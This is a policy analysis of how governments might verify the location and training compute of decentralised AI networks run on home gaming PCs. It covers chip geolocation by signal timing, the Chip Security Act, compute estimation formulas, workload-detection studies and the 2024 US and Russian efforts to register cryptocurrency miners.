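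The better estimate is less certain because it depends on how networks usually behave and not only on physics. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region covers at most 100 km per millisecond, and the servers use that figure. An owner 300 km away who leases a direct fibre line can reply in 3 milliseconds, and the servers will conclude that the chip is within 150 km. Leasing a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a government or a large smuggling ring could afford but the owner of a gaming PC would not pay.

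An owner who knows where the servers are can shift the estimated location with less effort by delaying replies to some servers more than others. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. In another, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted it by about 700 km. Checking the estimate against a chip registry would make this harder, because the false location would have to match the registered one every time.

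### Field tests in 2026

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the best error figures in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could check the provider's stated location without the chip maker's help. For two of the chips, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of small measuring devices whose positions are public. They also tested each result against 11 false locations in other parts of the world.

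| Machine | Measuring points used | Smallest maximum distance | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 data-centre chip | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of stated site | 11 of 11 |
| V100, an older data-centre chip | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of stated site | 11 of 11 |
| Rented machine in Sofia, other measuring points | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent with Sofia, but also with Reykjavik | 9 of 11 |

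The figures agree with the formula. The nearest measuring point to the B200 had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the B200 within 79 km of that point. The V100 had no working measuring point that close, so its result was worse. In the Sofia test, even the fastest reply left a circle more than 6,000 km wide, so Alpay and Alpay needed other evidence, such as which company ran the connection, to rule out Iceland. One measuring device in the B200 test reported a physically impossible time, apparently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place, so the locations of the measuring devices need checking too.

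These were cooperative tests on a few machines, and the false locations were mostly on other continents. The B200 timings also measured the connection to the host computer, not a signed reply from the GPU. To link the host to the GPU, the researchers record a fingerprint of the GPU based on how long its parts take to read from memory. They argue that this stops a decoy computer from answering for a chip elsewhere. However, a decoy at the stated address could answer the timing signals itself and forward only the fingerprint test to the distant chip, unless that test also had a tight time limit.

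Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of a signed version of the method on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The demonstration used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a government would not have to build its own network.

### What changes for a gaming PC at home

A home connection adds delay before the signal has gone anywhere, in the wireless link, the router and the internet provider's local network. The formula converts each extra millisecond into another 100 km. The table assumes a PC that is really 50 km from the nearest server:

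| Extra delay, there and back | Total round trip | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 ms | 50 km |
| 5 ms | 5.5 ms | 550 km |
| 10 ms | 10.5 ms | 1,050 km |
| 20 ms | 20.5 ms | 2,050 km |

A circle with a radius of 1,050 km around Berlin includes Paris, Warsaw and Kaliningrad. Adding more servers does not help much, since the home's own delay enlarges every circle. Paying for a faster line may not help either, because the test message is too small for extra megabits per second to reduce the delay much. Calibrated estimates could allow for a typical home delay, but they would be wrong for a home with an unusually good or bad connection.

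A shortage of nearby servers has the same effect. If the closest server is 1,000 km away, even a perfect connection can only show that the PC is within 1,000 km of it. Servers are easy to rent in big cities with many data centres, but volunteers also live elsewhere.

Gaming cards also have a problem with the signature. Nvidia's data-centre chips can produce attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity that others can check. Alpay and Alpay note that this requires special hardware that consumer cards lack, so a network of gaming PCs would have to rely on something like the fingerprint they tested. The fingerprint stayed stable on an RTX 5090 gaming card through six hours at full load, and they could tell that card from an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card every time. Those are different products, but a network may contain thousands of cards of the same model, and the researchers rely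 on earlier work by others for telling those apart.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the rate of false alarms, and whether the method can handle millions of chips, among the open questions. If 1 per cent of honest machines failed a check, a marketplace with 60,000 active machines, about the size of Salad, would get 600 false alarms each time it checked them all. The follow-up document recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious results over several hours or days. That suits data centres that run continuously, but it is harder to apply to home PCs, many of which are switched off at night or join a network for only a few hours.

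Timed signals could therefore support a rule requiring each node to report its country, at least for nodes far from a border. They could not supply the street address that a grid planner needs. Nor could they enforce a limit on cluster size, such as the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because they cannot distinguish 54 cards in one garage from 54 cards in different homes across a city.

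The lack of precision is an advantage for some owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that deliberately delay their replies so that the measurement only just confirms they are in the permitted region. With more secure hardware, a chip could measure its own position and reveal only that it was in an allowed area. A country-level check need not collect an address.

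### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, is the American proposal that comes closest to requiring such checks. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Smugglers often send chips legally to a company in a third country such as Malaysia, which relabels them, ships them on and disappears. BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls, has too few staff to follow each shipment.

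The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Rehman supports the bill's aims but criticises the text, and has no legal training. Covered chips that go abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic audits at the approved site, attestations by the company and timed signals from the chip. Only one would be needed, and the Commerce Department would decide which.

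The law would achieve much less if the department accepted a company's own statement, which is the weakest form of evidence. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The department would have one year after the bill became law to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original version. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

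Two other provisions resemble a reporting duty. The department would have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it is allowed to be, or finds signs of tampering. The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip the law covers.

**Machines inside the United States** are not subject to the main requirement, which applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". It therefore covers neither a gaming PC in Ohio nor an American data centre. In a worldwide network, only foreign members' machines could be covered.

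**Gaming cards** are a less certain case because their coverage depends on how "covered integrated circuit product" is defined. Existing US controls on AI chips apply to two classes of product, 3A090 and 4A090, which Ansari describes as performance-based. A definition tied to those classes could include the fastest gaming cards when they are sold abroad but would leave out slower ones. Even for the cards it included, the duty would concern smuggling, and nobody would have to report that a card had joined a computing network.

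By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to attach the bill, along with two others on exports to China, to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

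The negotiated draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says the draft was to go before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. As of that day it was not law, and the negotiators may have changed the wording that passed in committee in March.

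### Is it feasible? The industry and Nvidia

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it had joined other trade groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately said chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

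Foster has an interest in the bill, and no document supports the account. But other evidence does. In 2025 independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the H100 demonstration worked. The industry has a stronger case when it calls the technology "untested", since no published test has covered millions of chips whose owners are trying to cheat.

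Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that would take about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to four years. Cost estimates also vary. In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a few dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, would be enough to keep chips out of restricted countries. A later IAPS estimate was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both sums are small compared with the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027. But both estimates are for chips in data centres, and a system for private homes would probably need more servers.

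In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool is for owners who want to know where their chips are, but a law would have to deal with owners who want to hide them.

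Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Location checks enforced this way would be far more serious for owners, because a false alarm could stop a machine from working.

### China's objection

The tracking proposals appear to have alarmed the Chinese authorities, who questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that adding either would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that checking location with timed signals requires neither. The chip only has to answer a message, and the check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

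That may not reassure a foreign buyer who has to trust software from an American company under an American law. If enough buyers distrust the chips, they may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and fewer chips could then be checked. When lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing condemned the restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

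A decentralised network may have members in countries whose governments object to location checks. Timed signals work best with servers nearby, and they need the owner's cooperation because a firewall can block them. These governments could refuse to host the servers or tell owners not to respond. Officials elsewhere would then have only the machine's internet address and the owner's own report of where it is.

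## Can a report of compute use be checked?

An official can check the total compute behind a published model fairly well without monitoring anyone's home. Finding out what a particular home PC was doing is much harder. The official cannot tell AI training from a video game using evidence from outside the house, such as an electricity bill, and would need evidence from the machine itself.

### The total for a whole network

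The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives a language model's training compute (C) from its number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). Many writers use N for the parameters and call this the 6ND rule. Erben and colleagues explain that, for each token, running it through the model takes about two operations per parameter and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four, which makes six in total.

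The formula also works backwards. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies

D ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ / (6 × 72.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² tokens.

Lidin and colleagues give the same figure, 1.1 trillion. Any two of the three numbers determine the third, so this agreement doesn't prove that the numbers are correct. But a coordinator who publishes the model's size and the amount of text has in effect reported the total compute.

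The rule is accurate enough for this purpose. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. The main exception is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in which case P should include only the parameters in use.

### Testing the published figures

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to check because the finished model contains no record of it. Erben and colleagues therefore propose comparing the 6ND figure with the one from the hardware formula, which uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time.

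A network's hardware changes from day to day, but the European Commission (2025) allows for this in its guidelines. A provider can average the speeds of different chips, apply the formula separately to each period in which the number of chips stays constant, and add up the results. Suppose a network has 400 gaming cards for ten days and 1,000 for the next twenty, which makes 24,000 card-days. At 30 per cent of the RTX 4090's peak speed, the total is

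24,000 × 86,400 × 1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

The coordinator needs a log of how many cards were working each day, but not the owners' names or addresses.

In the Covenant run, each participant processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens a round. That is 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Eight B200 chips at peak speed could have performed about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 21 minutes that a round lasted, so they would have been running at 23 per cent of peak. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models, so the claim is plausible. If the coordinator had claimed ten times as much text, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their peak speed.

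The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. Comparing them could therefore miss underreporting near a threshold. For example, a network that reported 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the comparison would not reveal it.

Another problem for networks is deciding which machines to count. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates to the Covenant run at any time, but only 16.9 had their updates accepted. If their hardware was similar, counting every active machine would give a total 44 per cent higher than counting only accepted work. That difference exceeds the 30 per cent error the Commission allows, so a rule for networks would have to specify which count to use.

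### False figures and missing coordinators

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot detect fraud. The provider supplies all the inputs, and someone who falsifies them consistently will produce two estimates that agree. They discuss several ways to get evidence from elsewhere:

- Energy records: a regulator could make its own estimate from the electricity used in training. A network would have to collect these records from every host.
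- Cloud companies: their records could confirm how much computing a developer rented. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation.
- Test scores: more compute usually makes a better model, so a regulator could work back from a model's scores to its compute. This can be far off, since the poor score of Consilience 40B would have suggested a much smaller run than the real one.
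- Whistleblowers: employees could report false figures under legal protection. A volunteer project may have few employees, though many outsiders see part of its work.

The threat of a fine may do more than any of these to get a start-up to report accurately. The Commission can demand documents and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, the start-up Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

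If a network has no coordinator, an official has nobody to fine, and nobody is required to keep the token count and the log of machines or to answer questions when the two estimates disagree. If the participants publish the model, the official can count its parameters and test it, but would have to reconstruct the amount of training from whatever records the software left. If they keep the model to themselves, the official may not know that it exists.

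### Why different tasks look alike from outside

Games, film rendering, cryptocurrency mining and AI all require a graphics card to do many similar calculations. Any of them can keep the card close to full load for hours, and the card then draws a lot of power and gets hot, whatever the purpose of the calculations. An observer outside the house can therefore tell that the card is working hard, but not what it is calculating.

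**Electricity** use is the simplest example. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM consumed about 3,600 kWh a day during training, which is easy to notice at a single site. A gaming card that draws 450 watts for eight hours uses 3.6 kWh, a thousandth of that, and an electric heater can use as much in two hours. Ansari writes that even at a large site, power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. A household meter also measures the electricity used by other appliances, such as the oven and washing machine.

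**Internet traffic** varies so much between AI tasks that no single volume is typical. A Covenant participant uploaded about 2 GB every 21 minutes, or roughly 136 GB a day, which would be unusual for a household. A home PC that answers chatbot questions sends little more than text. Large transfers also have innocent causes, such as backing up family videos. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal machines that are training together, but only if companies share what they see. They add that there is little to see when machines exchange data infrequently, as in the INTELLECT-1 run, where they synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Addresses may not help either, because Covenant participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, which serves many ordinary websites. Their internet providers would have seen connections to Cloudflare,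 not to other participants.

**Provider records** are much more informative. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists energy use, chip-hours and network traffic among the records that cloud companies already keep on each job. The companies do not collect the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist want them to share these records so that a regulator can recognise compute structuring, but they assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and their plan does not cover machines at home. A marketplace could keep similar records of the jobs it sends to home cards, but those records would not include work the same cards did for another network.

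Public ledgers can show that somebody did useful work. The software that scored updates in the Covenant run checked whether each update improved the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. An idle machine would be unlikely to pass this test, so a record of accepted updates is better evidence than the owner's word. But the ledger identifies accounts, not machines. The Covenant figure of at least 70 participants is a count of accounts, and the true number may be higher because an account can change hands. Some participants also used more than the required eight chips, so the number of accounts does not show how much hardware was used.

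### What the chip itself could prove

Attestation can confirm a chip's identity and the software it is running, but gaming cards cannot provide attestation. Confirming the software also does not show how many operations the chip has performed.

Counting operations would require a meter inside the chip, which Ansari says still needs research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and power, which Nvidia built for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because the chip's internal software can access them. Another design would spread up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

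Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Gaming cards sold before then would still have no meter.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Available for a home gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|
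| Electricity meter | That the house used a lot of power | Which device or task used it | Yes |
| Internet traffic | Volume, timing and addresses | The task, if the traffic is encrypted | Yes, from the internet provider |
| Provider records | Hardware, hours and customer | The customer's code and data | Only for jobs sold through a marketplace |
| Public ledger | That an account's work was accepted | Which machine did it, and where | Only if the network keeps one |
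| The card's own sensors | The probable type of task | Whether the owner altered the readings | Yes, but unsigned |
| Probe on the power cable | The probable type of task | Which model the card is training | Only if someone installs one |
| Attestation | Which chip and software are in use | The number of operations, without a meter | No |

### How accurately can software recognise training?

In April 2026 Ansari cited a classifier that recognised AI training in cooperative data centres with 95 per cent accuracy, but found no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power. Three studies since then have measured how well readings from a card or its power cable reveal what the card is running.

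*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software trained to decide, from an Nvidia card's built-in sensors, whether the card is training an AI model. The sensors report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In tests on nine card models, three of them gaming cards, the software was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and raised a false alarm for 3.06 per cent of other work. Reading the sensors does not slow the card down, whereas a more detailed method described in the paper makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

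These results assume that the readings are genuine, but an owner who controls the computer can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working system would need sensors the owner cannot tamper with, signed readings and proof that the monitoring software itself is unaltered. Today's gaming cards can supply readings but lack these safeguards.

An inspector can avoid the problem by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 data-centre chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other tasks for five seconds at a time. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly by regular, brief dips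 in power use, which occur when the chip updates the model's parameters and spends much of its time waiting for memory. A household meter is far too slow to register these dips, and its readings include every other appliance. To use the probe, somebody would have to enter the home, open the PC and install it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe for the narrower task of checking whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The software learned the patterns of inference and idling and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the periods when the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent of those when it was idle. When Kimpson ran the software continuously and required three flags within five consecutive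 periods to raise an alarm, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This approach suits a data centre with a few regular tasks. It needs recordings of every permitted task, and when Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A home PC runs whatever its owner installs, so each new game could set off a similar false alarm. Falsified recordings are more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss training without any sign of a fault.

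Deliberate disguise also makes detection less accurate. Rahman and Tajdari's software still detected most disguised training, but only 43 per cent of the hardest kind when it had no earlier examples of that kind. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in the hardest case, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

The results provide little evidence about gaming, the most common use of a gaming card. Rahman and Tajdari list scientific computing, mining, rendering and idle cards among their 185 recordings of non-AI work, but no games. The two studies with probes each used a single data-centre chip. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for ordinary households.

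### Ten million households

Suppose, generously, that the 3.06 per cent rate also held for games, and that a government checked one gaming PC in each of ten million homes. None of these researchers proposes this, and Rahman and Tajdari note that plans for AI oversight generally leave out consumer hardware. If nobody was training a model, a single check would still flag

10,000,000 × 0.0306 = 306,000 households.

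Suppose that 1,000 of the homes were training a model for a network, about three times the number of machines contributed to the Pluralis-8B run. The software would detect 989 of them but also flag about 306,000 other homes. Officials would have to investigate about 310 households for each one they found training a model. For false alarms to equal correct detections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, roughly 300 times lower.

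Officials could wait for several flags in a row before acting. If each error were independent of the last, this would work very well:

| Flags in a row | Innocent households flagged | Participants caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306,000 | 989 |
| 2 | 9,400 | 978 |
| 3 | 290 | 967 |

But errors on the same machine are unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes someone's video editor for training, it will probably do so every time that person edits a video. Continuous monitoring also gives it many more chances to be wrong. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, ten million PCs in use for one hour a day would cause about 1.1 million false alarms daily. (That rate rests on a single alarm, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.)

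Even a correct flag may be of little use, because it shows only that a card was training some model, which could be a student's homework or a hobbyist's image generator. It doesn't identify the network or show whether the network is near a threshold.

The same software's flags are correct much more often where training is common. In a marketplace with 60,000 machines, 6,000 of which are training models, a single check would catch 5,934 of those and wrongly flag about 1,650 others, so nearly four in five flags would be correct. The marketplace also has job records to compare with the flags. An official could therefore use such software to test what a known network reports about its members, but not to search the general population for people who have reported nothing.

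## What happened when governments tried to count cryptocurrency miners?

The United States and Russia both began counting cryptocurrency miners in 2024, and both left out most people who mine at home. A lawsuit ended the American survey after a month. Russia's register continued, but seven months after it opened, an official estimated that only about 30 per cent of miners had joined. Mining is the closest real test of a reporting duty for decentralised computing networks because it also involves scattered machines that belong to firms and households.

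Miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a puzzle, and every guess uses electricity. The first miner to find an answer adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of all the guesses, so miners keep adding machines and run them day and night.

The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the guesses of many members and divides the rewards among them. A pool does much the same job as the coordinator of an AI network.

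### What the American survey asked

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, argued for its survey in its *Supporting Statement*. It estimated that mining used up to 2.2 per cent of the country's electricity and had more than tripled since 2019. Grid planners needed to know where the demand was because miners can move their machines to wherever electricity is cheap, while power stations take years to build.

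On 26 January 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal forms, allowed the agency to start at once. Companies had to answer every month until July. The Energy Mag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024) lists the questions:

- Sites: the number of facilities, and the name, street address and geographic coordinates of each.
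- Electricity: total consumption, the share that went to mining, the electricity company and the five largest energy suppliers.
- Machines: how many there were, their age, their highest and average power draw, and their highest and average hash rate.

This covers nearly all the facts about possession, location and use that a government might want from an AI network. Answering was compulsory, with civil and criminal penalties for refusal. The first version of the form left out the standard text on penalties, which EIA corrected in its *Non-substantive change request* (2024).

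The agency sent the form to 82 companies with about 150 facilities. The second part of its *Supporting Statement* says that EIA found them through websites, news articles, state business registers and its own earlier surveys. The 25 largest companies held about 95 per cent of the mining capacity the agency had identified. Because EIA did not know how much it had missed, it did not plan to estimate a national total from the answers. It expected companies with more than 90 per cent of the identified capacity to respond, partly because the largest ones already published information about themselves.

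The survey did not cover people who mined on personal computers at home. Even if it had gone ahead, it would have tested how well companies could be counted but shown little about counting households.

The agency promised to protect only the names of contact persons and any electricity bills, as far as public records law allowed. Other federal agencies could obtain a company's answers and use them for regulation or law enforcement. If mining proved to be concentrated in one part of the grid, the agency might also publish the location and electricity use of individual sites. It nevertheless told OMB that it expected no sensitive questions.

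### The Paperwork Reduction Act and the lawsuit

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. It must first publish its plan, give the public 60 days to comment, and estimate how long answering will take. Nobody can be punished for ignoring a form that needed this approval but did not get it.

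The Act allows emergency approval for up to 180 days without the usual comment period if the head of the agency determines that the normal procedure is reasonably likely to result in public harm. EIA argued that growing demand from miners could contribute to such harm if something unexpected happened to the grid. It pointed to its emergency surveys of fuel prices and supplies during the 1991 Iraq war and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. On 9 February, EIA also began the normal procedure for a three-year version of the mining survey.

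The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, which mines Bitcoin in Texas, sued on 22 February, one day before the first answers were due. The agency offered not to enforce the survey until 25 March and to lock away any answers it received. Judge Alan Albright considered this insufficient because the offer did not bind the other government defendants or address the cost of filling in the form.

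The judge explained the decision in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). The government had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs reported that they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After reading the form, the judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The judge treated the costs of completing the form as irreparable harm because companies cannot recover them from the government afterwards.

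The judge found that the facts the agency relied on to claim an emergency fell "far short" of justifying the faster route. The order, set to last 14 days, barred the government from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond, from collecting the data, and from sharing what it already had.

The agency's timetable supports the judge's doubts. It planned to collect data until the end of July and publish its findings in the second half of 2024. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the survey, wrote that normal approval takes several months and that the data would help prevent outages and price spikes in extreme weather the following winter. If the agency had followed the normal procedure from January, it might still have had some figures by that winter.

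The wrong time estimate would matter even more in a survey of private owners. If a marketplace had 60,000 machines, each with a different owner, a form that took half an hour would take 30,000 hours in total, and one that took 40 hours would take 2.4 million. A form for one gaming PC should be much shorter than one for a mining company, but an agency that had never tested its form on owners could only guess how long it would take them.

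### What the agency gave up, and what it has done since

On 26 February, before the next hearing, the agency withdrew the survey. The *Notice of Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024) required it to destroy all the answers, replace its notice of 9 February with a new one and allow another 60 days for comments. The government also paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal costs. Neither side admitted any wrongdoing. Albright closed the case on 1 March (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order*, 2024).

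The case therefore ended without a final judgment. The restraining order was a preliminary assessment made a day after the suit began, and it addressed the agency's procedure, not whether the government may ask miners such questions at all. The agreement left the agency free to try again through the normal process and the miners free to sue again. The judge did not decide whether the constitution limits such reporting duties.

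The agency told Fortune (2024) that it hoped to work with the industry on a clear account of mining's energy use. In July 2024 it held a public listening session on a second survey. According to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*, the agency planned to release a draft within months, though its adviser Stephen Harvey warned that approval might be more controversial than usual. The environmental law group Earthjustice welcomed the plan in *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey Requiring Cryptomining Companies* and urged the agency to finish the survey that year.

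In the meantime the agency had only estimates. It put mining at between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of US electricity consumption in EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), and the upper figure is nearly four times the lower one. A second method started from the sites themselves. The American Public Power Association quotes the agency's calculation for facilities with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, on the assumption that they run at 80 per cent of it:

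10,275 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 72 million MWh, or 72 TWh, a year.

The agency rounded this to 70 TWh, near the upper end of its range. It admitted it lacked good data for the 80 per cent.

In 2026 the agency turned to data centres in general and moved much more slowly. In March it started three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). The journalist Laila Kearney quoted its new administrator, Tristan Abbey, as expecting a "patchwork quilt" of findings before any main survey. In April, Abbey wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the agency planned to complete two rounds of pilots by the end of September, then run a compulsory national survey with public comment (EIA, 2026). The agency had reported in 2024 that an earlier voluntary attempt to get data from data centres was ineffective, but this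 time it was using volunteers to test the questions.

The EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover about 1,400 data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, once a year from 2027. The public can comment until 26 January. It is unclear from the notice whether answering would be compulsory.

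| | Mining survey, 2024 | Data-centre survey, proposed 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected filers | 82 companies | 1,400 respondents |
| Frequency | Monthly for six months | Once a year |
| Official time estimate | 0.5 hours per filing | About 8.7 hours per filing |
| Public comment first | No | Yes, 60 days |
| Use of individual answers | Regulation and law enforcement possible | Confidential, with only totals published |

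The new promise of confidentiality is based on a 2018 law on official statistics. Such a promise gives companies less reason to fear answering honestly, but totals alone would not help find a developer who has evaded a compute threshold, because officials would need to know who filed each report.

A network of private machines would fall outside the proposed survey anyway, because the survey would cover only single facilities that draw more than 1 MW. Reaching 1 MW would take about 2,200 gaming cards at 450 watts each, all in one data centre. The Covenant-72B run used roughly 160 B200 chips at any time, each drawing about 1 kW, so the whole run drew about a sixth of the threshold. Eighty of SPAN's home cabinets would together pass 1 MW, but they would be at 80 different houses. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from a Taiwanese news outlet, explains that a group of buildings counts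 as one facility if they share power and cooling systems, which separate houses do not.

### Russia's register and the household exemption

Russia legalised mining under a law that took effect on 1 November 2024. Companies and sole traders who mine must join a register at the Federal Tax Service and report the coins they obtain. Firms that host other people's mining machines have a separate register. Private individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month for it.

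That limit is generous. A modern Bitcoin machine draws about 3.5 kW, or 2,520 kWh in a month of continuous work, so a household can run two machines without registering but not three. The same limit would exempt far more AI hardware. A gaming card that works eight hours a day uses

0.45 kW × 8 × 30 = 108 kWh a month,

so 55 cards would stay within the limit, leaving aside the rest of each computer. Those cards would have more memory than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow in an unregistered cluster. An exemption that fits household miners could therefore let through an AI site that the strictest proposal treats as a matter for international inspectors.

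In June 2025 Ivan Chebeskov, Russia's deputy finance minister, estimated that about 30 per cent of miners had registered. The figure is rough because the government doesn't know exactly how many miners are unregistered. But these miners are businesses with valuable equipment and large electricity bills, so they should be easier to find than a volunteer with a gaming PC.

Russian miners have reasons not to register. Registration reveals their income to the tax service, and those who use cheap household electricity for a business risk losing the household rate. From January 2025 the government also banned mining in several regions short of electricity, so anyone who kept mining there could not register without admitting to an offence.

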